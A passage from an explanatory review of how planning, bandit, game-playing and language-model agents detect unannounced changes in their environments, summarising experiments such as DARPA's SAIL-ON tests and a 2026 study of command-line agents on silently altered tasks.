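| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 24% | 16.5% |

The number of motors that could have changed explains much of the pattern. The Humanoid has 16 motors and about five probes, so it can't test each motor even once. Extra probes help much more when they are chosen carefully than when they are chosen at random. In a separate test on four of the robots, raising the number of probes from two to six increased the detection rate from 20% to 69% for the new method, and from 9% to 17% for random probes.

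Finding more faults didn't always lead to better performance. On the Ant, a competing method that detected only 6% of the faults scored slightly higher on the later tasks than the new method (0.977 against 0.973), because the fallback policy was already nearly good enough. The lower limits should have held at least 90% of the time, but about 15% of them failed in a test on four robots.

The method assumes that at most one part fails, that the designer listed the parts in advance, and that a weaker part gives a proportionally weaker response. It gained little on mild faults, whose responses are hard to distinguish from noise. It also did worse than the best rivals in a simulated supply chain, where delivery times and backlogs obscure the response to a test order. All the results come from simulations, and Nguyen and Huynh leave safety limits on probes to future work. That limits what an agent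 can check this way, since a robot can safely pulse a motor but shouldn't skid near stairs to check whether the railing is still there.

### Probing when suspicion rises

An agent can save on probes by timing them. Banerjee and colleagues propose a rule with two thresholds, a lower one B and an upper one A. The agent tracks a change statistic and picks its policy as follows:

- At or below B, it follows the best policy for the old world.
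- Between B and A, it takes the most informative action available in each state, which is the one with the largest KL divergence between the new and old models.
- Above A, it declares a change and switches to the best policy for the new world.

If B equals A, the agent never probes, and if B is zero, it probes all the time until the alarm.

The choice of statistic matters when the habitual policy gives no evidence. CUSUM stays constant in the corridor, so a parcel robot using it would never reach the threshold B and never try the door. Shiryaev's probability keeps rising there, so a robot using it tries the door after about 52 trips if the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 per trip and B is 5%. If the door fails to open, the probability of a change falls to about 0.7%, and the robot tries again about 45 trips later. The time between tries therefore depends on how often doors change.

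The robot also tries the door more often when trying is most useful. If the door opens, the probability jumps to about 19%, and the robot tries again on the next trip. Five successes in a row raise it to about 99%. A robot that kept trying only once every 45 trips would need 180 more trips after the first success to get the other four.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated shop that orders stock each day. At some unknown time, customer demand changes from an average of two units a day to a uniform distribution. The table gives the shop's total cost, with later costs counting slightly less, when each unit of unmet demand costs it 200.

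| Ordering policy | Room for 20 units | Room for 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Told when demand changes | 4,229 | 2,445 |
| Two thresholds | 5,051 | 2,728 |
| One threshold, no probing | 5,678 | 2,902 |
| Random orders | 27,655 | 13,623 |

A shop that doesn't know when the change happens has higher costs than one that does. Probing removed 43% of this extra cost in the larger shop and 38% in the smaller one. The larger shop had more to gain because its most informative policy provided 8.45 units of evidence per day, compared with 2.56 for its ordinary policy. In the smaller shop, the most informative policy provided 1.72 units and the ordinary policy 1.42. Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave each shop the lowest cost, so a shop that had to guess them would probably save less.

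Because the rule looks only one step ahead, it gives the parcel robot no reason to walk towards the door from the middle of a long corridor, where every action has a KL divergence of zero. In principle, an agent can solve the whole problem by treating "which world am I in?" as a hidden part of the state and planning with both its location and its probability of a change. Its plan then automatically includes the value of looking. This takes a lot of computation, though, and an approximate version led to slightly higher costs than the two-threshold rule in all six shops that Banerjee and colleagues simulated.

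*Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli, 2022) studies a simpler agent that never probes and switches policy once. Even for this agent, the best threshold for switching depends on its current state. The paper leaves to future work agents that adjust their actions according to how strongly they suspect a change.

### Choosing the most revealing action

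The two-threshold rule needs models of the environment before and after the change to work out which action is most informative. Sometimes that action is clear from the structure of the problem, without the models. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, define the "best QCD policy" (for quickest change detection) as the one that detects a change fastest. They find that in the shop this policy is to keep the shelves full.

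A shop that starts the day with four units and sells them all learns only that customers wanted at least four. Suppose they wanted ten, and that under the new model any demand from 0 to 20 is equally likely. Selling out has a likelihood ratio of only about 5.7, but a shop with 20 units in stock would see the true demand, which has a ratio of about 1,250. Whatever the change in demand, a full shelf reveals everything a smaller stock would, so no other policy can give more evidence to a detector that watches the stock. However, a full shelf adds storage costs, and in Banerjee and colleagues' version, storing a unit costs five times as much as buying it.

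The agent in this later paper learns by trial and error and has no model of the shop, so its detector runs a CUSUM on the daily reward, much as Yang's detector runs one on a world model's loss. Chen and colleagues assume changes are rare enough for the agent to finish learning before the next one.

If the agent knows neither the new model nor a universal answer, it has to find the revealing action while it looks for the change. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, do this with a mixture. With probability ε their detector takes a random action. Otherwise, it takes the action that would be most informative if its current estimate of the new world were right. In the limit of very rare false alarms, the average delay is at most

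8/(1 − ε) × ln(1/α) / D*

where α is the allowed chance of a false alarm within a set period and D* is the KL divergence of the most informative action. The factor of 8 is large, but the number of actions doesn't appear. A robot that uses the mixture on 1,000 doors soon directs most of its pushes to the one that looks suspicious, instead of spending about 22,000 pushes on testing them all equally often.

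In the limit, the formula leaves out the time spent searching, since any part of the delay that doesn't grow with ln(1/α) drops out. This may be why Nguyen and Huynh's adaptation of the method, with about five probes, detected only 6% of the faults on the Ant and none on the Humanoid. The formula also leaves out any reward that the agent gives up by testing, which is the main concern in the next group of problems.

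### Why efficient learners notice late

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. Its regret is the payoff it misses by not always choosing the best option at the time. When payoffs don't change, a good algorithm tries poor options less and less often, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of steps. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that if payoffs can change, the regret of an algorithm with this property can't grow more slowly than T / ln T, which is almost as bad as never learning.

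An agent can miss a change because it rarely tries its poor options. Suppose an algorithm tries its worst option 50 times on average in 100,000 steps. That averages 0.1 tries per 200 steps, so in at least one of the 500 stretches of 200 steps, the chance of any try is 10% or less. If the worst option becomes the best at the start of that stretch, the agent will probably not try it during those 200 steps. The number of tries grows only with ln T, where T is the total number of steps, so the length of these stretches grows in proportion to T / ln T.

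An agent that wants to notice such changes has to keep trying poor options, which raises its regret when nothing changes. The best possible regret then grows roughly as √(LT), where L is the number of stable periods. The parcel robot follows the same pattern, and with its best schedule of tries it loses about 113 seconds × √(number of repairs × number of trips).

In *forced exploration*, the agent regularly tries every option, whatever its estimates, and accepts that this may lose some reward. The extra data go to a separate change detector for each option. When a detector raises an alarm, the agent discards its old data and starts learning again.

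An agent that steadily forgets old results doesn't need a change detector. Garivier and Moulines analyse two versions of an algorithm that picks the option with the highest sum of average payoff and a bonus, which is larger for options with fewer tries. One version gives older results less and less weight, and the other uses only a sliding window of recent steps. In both, the data on a neglected option fade and its bonus rises until the agent tries it again, without a separate rule for exploring. When payoffs change abruptly, the regret of both versions grows at close to the lowest possible rate.

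An agent that forgets old results discards good data even when the world hasn't changed for years. It also has to decide how fast to forget. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives the best window length as K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) for K options and T steps, where V is the total amount by which payoffs may change. With five options, 100,000 steps and a V of 10, the window is about 794 steps, but an agent rarely knows V in advance. The agent must also store every result in the window, which takes a lot of memory when T is large.

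### A leading method whose tests stay silent

MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021, is meant to keep regret growing as slowly as possible without knowing how often or how much the world changes. It runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over stretches of different lengths, so that new copies keep retrying options that older ones have dropped. It uses two tests to decide when to restart all the copies. One checks whether a copy has earned much more than the agent estimated was possible, which would reveal that a neglected option has improved. The other checks whether recent rewards have fallen far below the estimates.

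Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, show that the tests can't respond in any run of practical length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap that each test measures can't exceed 1. The threshold for the first test is at least

54 × (log₂ T + 1) × ln T / √T

which is about 35 for a run of 100,000 steps. The second test's threshold is a third as high, or about 12. Gerogiannis and colleagues put the shortest run in which the tests can work at 1.24 billion steps. By their own formula the second test alone could respond from about 80 million, but only in the most favourable case. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for a bandit with two options, the minimum is 143 billion. MASTER's guarantee still holds for long enough runs, but its limit on regret is higher than the worst regret possible until T exceeds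 4 × 10¹⁴.

Gerogiannis and colleagues then ran bandits with five options for 100,000 steps, 4,000 times per setting. In the ordinary version, each change moved the payoffs of some options by 0.1 to 0.4. In the hard version, the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. They compared MASTER with two detectors based on the generalised likelihood ratio. GLRklUCB, by Besson and colleagues, uses forced exploration, and QCD+UCB does not. The table gives the average number of changes each method declared.

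| Changes per run, on average | Version | MASTER | Detector with forced exploration | Detector without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 0 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | Hard | 0 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 0 | 54 | 58 |
| 100 | Hard | 0 | 21 | 37 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 0 | 137 | 140 |
| 1,000 | Hard | 0 | 79 | 110 |

MASTER never declared a change, and in the ordinary version its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random on 5% of steps. The detectors had the lowest regret overall. They beat random restarts even when the restart rate was set from the true frequency of changes, with one exception, for the detector with forced exploration in the ordinary version.

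More surprisingly, the detectors without forced exploration did better than the one with it, although the argument about neglected options suggests the opposite. The short runs probably explain this. When options differ by only a few hundredths, an ordinary algorithm needs thousands of tries to rule one out, so in 100,000 steps it is still trying all of them regularly. The lower bound by Garivier and Moulines concerns runs longer than these, in which the gaps between tries become very long.

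The experiments also compared detection with random restarts but not with steady forgetting, such as a sliding window or gradually fading data. Every environment in them changed abruptly, which suits a detector. An agent that forgets steadily can follow slow drift that a detector would miss, though even its regret grows in proportion to T if payoffs keep changing at a steady rate.

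## How well have planning and game-playing agents done in tests?

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme scored agents on whether their alarms came too early or too late, whereas the bandit experiments counted how many changes each method declared. The programme kept the changes secret from the agents' designers. Its researchers ran tests in Monopoly, a three-dimensional version of CartPole and simulated smart homes. A test based on Angry Birds uses the same format. The results for the games and CartPole date from 2022 and 2023.

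### How the tests score an agent

Each test consists of many *trials*, and each trial is a sequence of episodes such as games or days. The first episodes are normal. The evaluators then introduce one change that affects every later episode. The agent isn't told when this happens. In the Monopoly evaluation, the agent's designers didn't know what the changes were, and the evaluators didn't know how the agent worked.

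The main score is the share of *correctly detected trials* (CDTs), in which the agent reports novelty after it appears and never before. The second is the share of trials with a premature alarm. The third is the average number of changed episodes that pass before the alarm in correctly detected trials. Agents also get scores for how well they do their task after the change, usually relative to a baseline agent that doesn't adapt.

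An agent can get a perfect score on any one detection measure without detecting anything. In the smart-home test, each trial lasted 200 days and the change came on a random day between day 30 and day 50. The table compares three fixed schedules with OTACON, the smart-home system from Holder and colleagues, over all its trials.

| Strategy | Correctly detected | Premature alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
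| Never raise an alarm | 0% | 0% | None |
| Always raise it on day 30 | 5% | 95% | 0 days |
| Always raise it on day 51 | 100% | 0% | 11 days |
| OTACON | 59% | 3% | 21 days |

The schedule that waits for day 51 beats OTACON on all three scores, but only because it uses the evaluators' timetable. Holder and colleagues accept that an agent can raise its CDT score by waiting, but they argue that it shouldn't benefit overall. The agent doesn't know when or whether a change will come. It also gets the correct answers it needs for retraining only after it raises an alarm, so waiting hurts its performance on the task.

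The share of premature alarms also depends on how long the normal period lasts. OTACON raised 24 premature alarms in 720 trials with about 40 normal days each, or one per 1,200 normal days. At that rate, a home that changes once in ten years would have about three false alarms for every real change. The test doesn't cover such long normal periods, because every trial contains a change within the first 50 days.

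### Monopoly: checking events against the rules

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly agent that holds a written model of the rules. The agent predicts the board from the actions the simulator reports, and compares this prediction with the board it sees. For example, if a player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail, the agent predicts that the player will have $450. If the player has $477 instead, the agent concludes that a rule has changed, then tries every fine from $1 to $500 and finds that only $23 fits. It also raises an alarm if a player takes an unknown action, a legal move fails or a forbidden one succeeds.

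None of these observations is possible under the old rules, so the agent can conclude from a single one that the rules have changed, without having to consider bad luck. For example, the dice determine where a player lands, but they can't change a fine from $50 to $23.

The team that built the simulator also ran the evaluation, which covered more than 60 changes in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. Each tournament contained one change to the available actions, the interactions between players or the relations between properties. The agent had a CDT score of 100% for every type and difficulty of change except hard relation changes, where it scored 80%, and it raised no false alarms.

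The agent missed changes because of how it played. One of the changes makes a player who owns a whole colour group build on all of its properties at once. If this applies to the expensive green group, it has no effect until someone owns that whole group, which the agent might never do in a tournament. A small chance of triggering a change in each game is enough to explain the score. If the agent triggered a change in only 1.7% of games, it would miss that change in about 20% of tournaments with 95 games left.

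The same group's earlier agent did much worse when outsiders chose the changes. *An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a CDT score of 100% in the group's own tests, with ten tournaments of 20 games for each change. But the group counted all ten tournaments as one trial, so a single detection was enough if there were no false alarms. In the outside evaluation, with more than 50 hidden changes and 500 tournaments, the agent scored 31% for new or altered kinds of object, 72% for altered attributes such as the size of a fine, and 23% for altered board layouts. The best competitor scored 15%, 68% and 9%.

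The researchers had already identified the main reason an agent misses changes, which is that it doesn't take the actions that would reveal them. For example, an agent that has built a hotel is probably winning and won't sell it, so it never discovers that the rules for selling have changed. The outside evaluations of 2022 and 2023 used different categories of change, so scores may have risen partly because the changes were easier, as well as because the agent was better.

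Detecting the changes helped the agent win. In the group's own 2023 tests, it won 82% to 90% of games with its novelty handling switched on, depending on the category, and 68% to 76% with it switched off.

### Watching only success or reward

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on a clone of Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combined eight changes, such as inverted gravity and a fan that blows objects sideways, with five physical situations, such as rolling and sliding. For each of the 40 combinations, an agent played 40 trials, each with 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones.

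The agents watched for a change in their *pass rate*, the share of tasks they solved. Three of them followed hand-written strategies from an Angry Birds competition, and a fourth shot at random. The researchers tried one detector that compared the pass rates in two successive windows of tasks, and another that compared the latest window with the agent's pass rate in training. The windows covered five or ten tasks, and the second detector used a threshold of 1.5 or 2 standard deviations.

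For the three competition agents, the best setting was the comparison with training, using a window of ten tasks and a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. A threshold of 2 may have done worse because it can miss even a change that makes every task impossible. If an agent normally passes one task in five, its pass rate over ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so a fall from 20% to zero is just over 1.5 standard deviations. With a window of five tasks, a threshold of 1.5 would miss the fall too.

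The looser threshold causes more false alarms. Even if nothing changes, an agent that passes half its tasks on average will have a pass rate more than 1.5 standard deviations from that average in 11% of ten-task windows, compared with 2% for a threshold of 2. The published scores probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the researchers chose each agent's setting by its CDT score on the same test.

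| Player | Correctly detected trials | Average delay in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 1.07 |
| Datalab (planning agent with six strategies) | 45% | 8 |
| Eagle's Wing (five strategies) | 45% | 10 |
| Random shots | 28% | 16 |
| Pig Shooter (always aims at a pig) | 15% | 5 |

The shortest possible delay is 1, because the count includes the task on which the agent raises the alarm. Pig Shooter has the shortest delay of the four agents but the lowest share of correct detections. Its results rarely vary within a trial, so it raises few correct alarms, but those few come quickly. The delay score leaves out the changes it misses, so they don't make its score worse.

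None of the agents were right as often as an alarm at a random task would be. If each number of normal tasks from 1 to 40 is equally likely, an alarm at one randomly chosen task in each trial would be right in about 69% of trials, with an average delay of about 20 tasks. An alarm that always came at task 41 would be right every time, with the same delay. When the competition agents were right, they were faster than either of these alarms.

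The 47 human players did far better than the agents, but they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm, because they played only one to four normal tasks before the change. Someone with a 1% chance of a false alarm per task would raise one in about 2.5% of these short trials, but in about 19% of trials as long as the agents'. Still, guessing can't explain how quickly people noticed the changes, since they nearly always did so on the first changed task. They were slowest with changes that can't be seen until a bird runs into them, such as a stronger updraft, but even those took only about 1.2 tasks to notice.

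People also looked at the screen, while the agents' detectors used only passes and failures, and the agents fail some normal tasks too. When the slingshot moved from the left side to the right, people detected the change in every trial, while Datalab and Eagle's Wing detected it in 27% and 28% of trials. The agents could have used similar visual information, because they received a list of the objects in each scene with their shapes and colours.

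*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, September 2026) also relies on a single measure of success. The researchers trained two agents to cooperate. A speaker sees the colour of a target and sends a message to a listener, which sees coloured landmarks and moves. Both get the same reward, which depends on how close the listener gets to the target. Halfway through the 40,000 training episodes, the researchers either gave the landmarks new colours or changed the reward so that the target became the landmark farthest from the original one.

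Their detector, PPR (Patterns of Past Rewards), works in three steps:

1. It averages the team's reward over the last eight episodes.
2. It tracks how much this average has been jumping recently.
3. It compares the latest ten readings with earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the two groups hardly overlap.

The researchers also tested a version without the second step and one that runs the comparison on raw rewards. The table gives averages over three runs.

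| Change | Detector | Alarms before the change | Delay in episodes | Further alarms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward rule | PPR | 10.7 | 251 | 11.0 |
| New reward rule | Averaged reward | 298 | 104 | 286 |
| New reward rule | Raw reward | 0 | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 |
| New colours | PPR | 8.3 | 262 | 10.3 |
| New colours | Averaged reward | 300 | 52 | 296 |
| New colours | Raw reward | 0.3 | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0 |

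The averaged-reward detector had the shortest delays, but they are not evidence that it detected anything. It raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes before the change, so its next alarm would have come after roughly that long even if nothing had changed. PPR's false alarms came about 2,000 episodes apart, so the alarms it raised about 250 episodes after a change were probably real detections, although there were only three runs per change.

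The averaging causes many of the false alarms. With two groups of ten independent readings, one group lies entirely above the other by chance only about once in 92,000 comparisons. But each reading here is an average over eight episodes and shares seven of them with the next reading, so the latest ten readings tend to rise or fall together and often separate from the earlier ones. The agents were also still learning, which changes their rewards even when the world stays the same.

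SAIL-ON's main score would rank the three detectors very differently. PPR raised premature alarms in every run, so its CDT score would be zero. The raw-reward detector would score 33% on the new reward rule because of one alarm that came more than 18,000 episodes late. Even with PPR, an operator would get about 20 alarms per run, and only one would signal the change.

### Allowing for normal variation

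In the 2022 three-dimensional CartPole test, Boult and colleagues' agent had to detect changes in a world that varies a great deal even without them, partly because moving balls sometimes hit the cart. The agent uses a simulator to predict the result of each push, but it receives rounded positions and speeds and can't set up the simulator exactly, so its predictions are wrong even when nothing has changed.

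The agent learns how large these errors and other measurements normally get, then looks for episodes that are unusual as a whole:

1. In 3,000 normal runs, it records its 64 measures, such as the highest speed of a ball or the error in the predicted angle of the pole.
2. For each measure, it fits a curve to the 100 most extreme values. This uses *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums and minimums, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the ordinary values.
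3. At each time step of a test, it uses these curves to calculate how unusual the current values are, and adds up the results.
4. It compares the pattern of these totals over the whole episode with the normal pattern, using the KL divergence.
5. It accumulates the evidence from one episode to the next, with some smoothing so that a single collision doesn't trigger an alarm.

The researchers added the last two steps because an alarm based on single time steps would almost certainly go off falsely at some point in hundreds of episodes. They also built a version that assumes bell curves instead of using extreme value theory. At first it raised a premature alarm in every trial. After they made it ignore values within three standard deviations of the average, it still did so in 28% of trials with altered balls and 23% of trials in which the balls behaved differently.

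The version with extreme value theory raised no false alarms in 360 test runs, each with 20 to 40 normal episodes. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate is below about one in 3,600 normal episodes, with 95% confidence. It was slower than the bell-curve version, taking 3.8 episodes instead of 2.7 to detect altered balls, and 8.6 instead of 4.9 to detect altered behaviour.

| Kind of change | Detected | Runs in which the agent still balanced normally |
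|---|---|---|
| Different balls | 100% | 93% |
| Balls behave differently, for example by aiming at the cart | 100% | 46% |
| Relations, such as a tilted floor | 3% | 99% |
| Interactions between balls | 1% | 98% |

The agent's designers had guessed that relation changes would include tilted floors and altered friction. They suspect that the effects were smaller than the errors from collisions and the imperfect simulator. For interactions, the agent had pooled the measurements of all the balls, which can hide a pattern between two of them. The agent detected every change in the balls, even though most didn't harm its balancing. The most harmful change in behaviour took 4 episodes to detect, and the mildest took 15.

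OTACON had to identify what the person living in a smart home was doing, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. It builds a probability model of normal readings and calculates the surprisal of each new one. A run-length detector like the one by Adams and MacKay then looks for a lasting shift in the surprisals. After an alarm, OTACON discards the data from before the estimated change and retrains, but only if its accuracy has dropped.

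Holder and colleagues tested eight kinds of change in 90 trials each. The "missed" column is the remainder after correct detections and premature alarms.

| Change | Correctly detected | Premature alarm | Missed | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors start working | 17% | 0% | 83% | 103 |
| The person's routine shifts | 94% | 3% | 2% | 13.5 |
| Another person's data mixed in | 90% | 2% | 8% | 6.5 |
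| Sensors in one room switched off | 17% | 1% | 82% | 95 |
| Visitors in the home | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Cold sets off motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 32% | 36.5 |
| The person pretends to go out | 87% | 0% | 13% | 19 |
| Activities speed up | 22% | 0% | 78% | 48 |

OTACON did worst on the three changes that barely affected its accuracy, which Holder and colleagues call nuisance novelties. They argue that the cold was harder to detect than a change in someone's habits because it affects all the motion sensors slightly instead of a few of them strongly.

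Two standard methods for detecting drift did worse than OTACON overall. One tracks the classifier's errors, which vary so much from day to day that it raised a premature alarm in 76% to 100% of trials even after tuning. The other compares the recent distribution of each measurement with its past distribution. After tuning, it raised an alarm only when at least 60% of the measurements had shifted, which suits a change that affects every room, such as the cold. It beat OTACON on the cold, with 90% correct detections, 9% premature alarms and a delay of 30 days, but on the shift in routine it raised a premature alarm in 88% of trials.

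Unlike the bandit experiments, the smart-home test also compares detection with steady forgetting. Holder and colleagues built a learner that has no detector and retrains after every day on its latest 100,000 examples. OTACON adapted about as well in most cases, better with the second person's data, and somewhat worse with the switched-off sensors, the cold and the faster activities. The learner without a detector had an advantage because it received correct answers from the first day, while OTACON received them only after raising an alarm.

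### New events or only new odds?

A detector's score depends on whether a change produces observations that were impossible before or only alters how often familiar ones occur. The researchers didn't sort their changes this way, so the counts below are based on their descriptions of the changes.

| Test | Changes that one observation could reveal | What the detector watched |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Every rule change described in detail | The rules |
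| Angry Birds | All eight | Pass rate |
| Speaker and listener | Both, for an observer who sees colours, positions and rewards | Team reward |
| Smart homes | One of eight | Surprisal of the readings, and accuracy |
| CartPole | Some of the changes to the balls | 64 measures of the scene |

Only the Monopoly agent made full use of such observations. In Angry Birds, five of the eight changes show on the screen, and the other three become visible as soon as an object meets the altered force. In the speaker-listener test, the speaker saw a target colour that had never occurred in 20,000 episodes, but PPR took about 260 episodes to raise an alarm because it used only the reward.

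In the smart home, the extra sensors had reported only zeros before the change. An alarm set to go off at a sensor's first reading above zero would probably have caught this change within a day, but OTACON missed it in 83% of trials. The other seven changes are more like the door that opens less often, because they mostly rearrange ordinary readings. OTACON detected 65% of them on average.

In CartPole, the evidence an agent needs to detect a change in ball size depends on whether the ball is smaller or larger. The center of a smaller ball can get closer to the wall than that of any ball in training, so one such position is enough to reveal the change. The center of a larger ball can't get as close, but a normal ball may also stay away from the wall for a while, so the agent has to notice that close approaches have stopped.

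Changing the dice or card odds would test how well agents handle a shift in probabilities alone. Thai and colleagues listed extra dice as a possible change in 2022, but both Monopoly papers report scores only by broad category, so they give no separate result for altered odds. Extra dice eventually produce a total that was impossible under the original rules, but the rule-checking that Thai and colleagues describe would miss a loaded die because it doesn't count how often each roll comes up.

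The same gap applies to changes in opponents' behavior. A rival that starts bidding more aggressively still makes only allowed bids. Thai and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose that the agent learn how likely each opponent is to take each action, so that it could detect a shift in those probabilities.

A tournament of 100 games would give the agent enough data to find loaded dice, since it contains many more rolls than the 241 or so required in the earlier example. But the agent would have to add up the evidence from all the games.

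## Do language-model agents notice when their assumptions fail?

An agent built on a language model usually has no change detector. It reads text, such as an instruction or the output of a command, and writes the next command. Its training gives it expectations about how computers behave, such as being able to save files in its working folder. But it keeps no table of probabilities for those expectations, no running total of evidence and no alarm threshold. The model computes a probability for each word it might write next, but agents don't normally use these probabilities to judge whether a command's output is surprising.

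Whether a language-model agent notices a change depends on how it interprets what it reads. If a command returns "Operation not permitted", the agent may conclude that it mistyped something, that the machine had a temporary fault, or that the machine no longer works as expected.

The agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can adapt only through its *context*, the text the model can currently read. Run and Ding (2026) survey such agents in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They point out that older parts of the context can mislead the agent after a change, but can become useful again if the old conditions return. Many evaluations measure success on new tasks or improvement with a longer context, but Run and Ding argue that neither shows whether an agent can recover from a change or ignore outdated evidence.

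### Altering a task without telling the agent

The September 2026 paper *When Successful Strategies Fail* tests recovery directly. Its agents work through a computer's command line on tasks such as starting a server or summarising log files. The researchers built a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 to alter each task:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
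2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable folder or a particular version of a program.
3. It designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions, and writes a new solution. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the new solution works, the original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts. Every successful attempt must deal with the change, and none of the eight may cheat the grader.

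The environment changes before the agent starts, so the agent has no record of its own from before the change. Its old model of the environment is whatever it learned to expect in training.

Seven models attempted 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, five times each, with at most 32 rounds of commands per attempt. The table gives their success rates. The paper gives no version dates for two of the models.

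| Model | Version | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 March 2026 | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31 July 2026 | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No date given | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | Beta labelled 0309 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
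| Mistral-Large-3 | No date given | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

The average also fell on two harder sets of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on one and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the other. Skill at the original tasks didn't reliably predict how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored about 12 points lower than both on the altered ones. More reasoning between commands helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at its highest setting than at its medium one.

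An altered task can be harder even for an agent that knows what has changed, so some of the loss doesn't come from failing to notice. To separate the two causes, the researchers gave the models a third version of each task, whose instruction stated the change but not how to handle it. This recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% depending on the model. The remaining loss comes from the difficulty of the altered task. The recovered part probably overstates the loss from not noticing, since an agent that learns of the change at the start also avoids using its first commands on a plan that can't work.

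GPT-5.5 wrote the changes, helped decide which ones to keep and took the test, so its score is hard to compare with the others. AGNI discards any change that GPT-5.5 never overcomes, which favours GPT-5.5. But each change targets an assumption from GPT-5.5's attempts, which could favour models that work differently. The second effect seems small, because all the models used the altered component in more than 90% of their attempts.

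### From seeing the evidence to acting on it

The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to label how far each attempt at an altered task got. An agent *recognised* the change if it explicitly treated some output as unexpected. It *diagnosed* the change if it identified the new condition well enough to act on it, and it *revised* its strategy if it got past the obstacle with a different method.

| Model | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
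|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

The two models detected a problem about equally often. When they did, GPT-5.5 identified the cause almost every time, and Grok-4.20 identified it about 69% of the time.

The two models have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 failed 25.5% of its attempts at altered tasks and didn't recognise the change in 19.4%, so missed changes could explain up to three-quarters of its failures. Grok-4.20 failed 64.5% of its attempts, and missed changes could explain at most a third of those failures. Many of the others came after it had recognised that something was wrong. It also failed 28% of the original tasks, so the changes may not have caused all of its failures.

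An agent can notice evidence of a change and still explain it away, as GPT-5.5 did in one failed task. The task was to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files. In the altered version, the files used a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. GPT-5.5 noticed that counts of zero were suspicious, repeated similar searches, and concluded that the words weren't there. GPT-5.4-mini got the same zeros in one of its attempts, looked at the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and found 4, 3 and 8 lines. The zeros didn't prove that anything had changed, since a log could lack all three words, but looking at the bytes was an easy way to find out.

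In another task, an agent had to build a login service that would start from a single file. The altered machine had a setting that let the program build normally but made it crash when it started. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 only checked that the file existed, so it never saw the error. In another, it launched the program, read the error message and fixed the problem.

The next table shows how often each model repeated a failed approach and how often its attempts succeeded after it found a way past the obstacle.

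| Model | Attempts with a retry | Chance that one retry leads to another | Success if it diagnosed first | Success if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% | 86% | 59% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% | 87% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% | 64% | 22% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% | 64% | 20% |
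| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1% | 35% | 57% | 16% |

Every model did better when it had worked out the cause before changing its method. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success, because some changes may be easier both to diagnose and to get around.

The three models that lost the fewest points rarely retried twice in a row. GPT-5.4-mini was the exception, because it seldom retried, but after one retry it was as likely as not to retry again. In one task, the altered machine blocked `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after its terminal closes. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini kept trying to start the server with `nohup` and never got it working. In another, it read the log, stopped using `nohup` and passed every test.

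### A random failure or a missing tool

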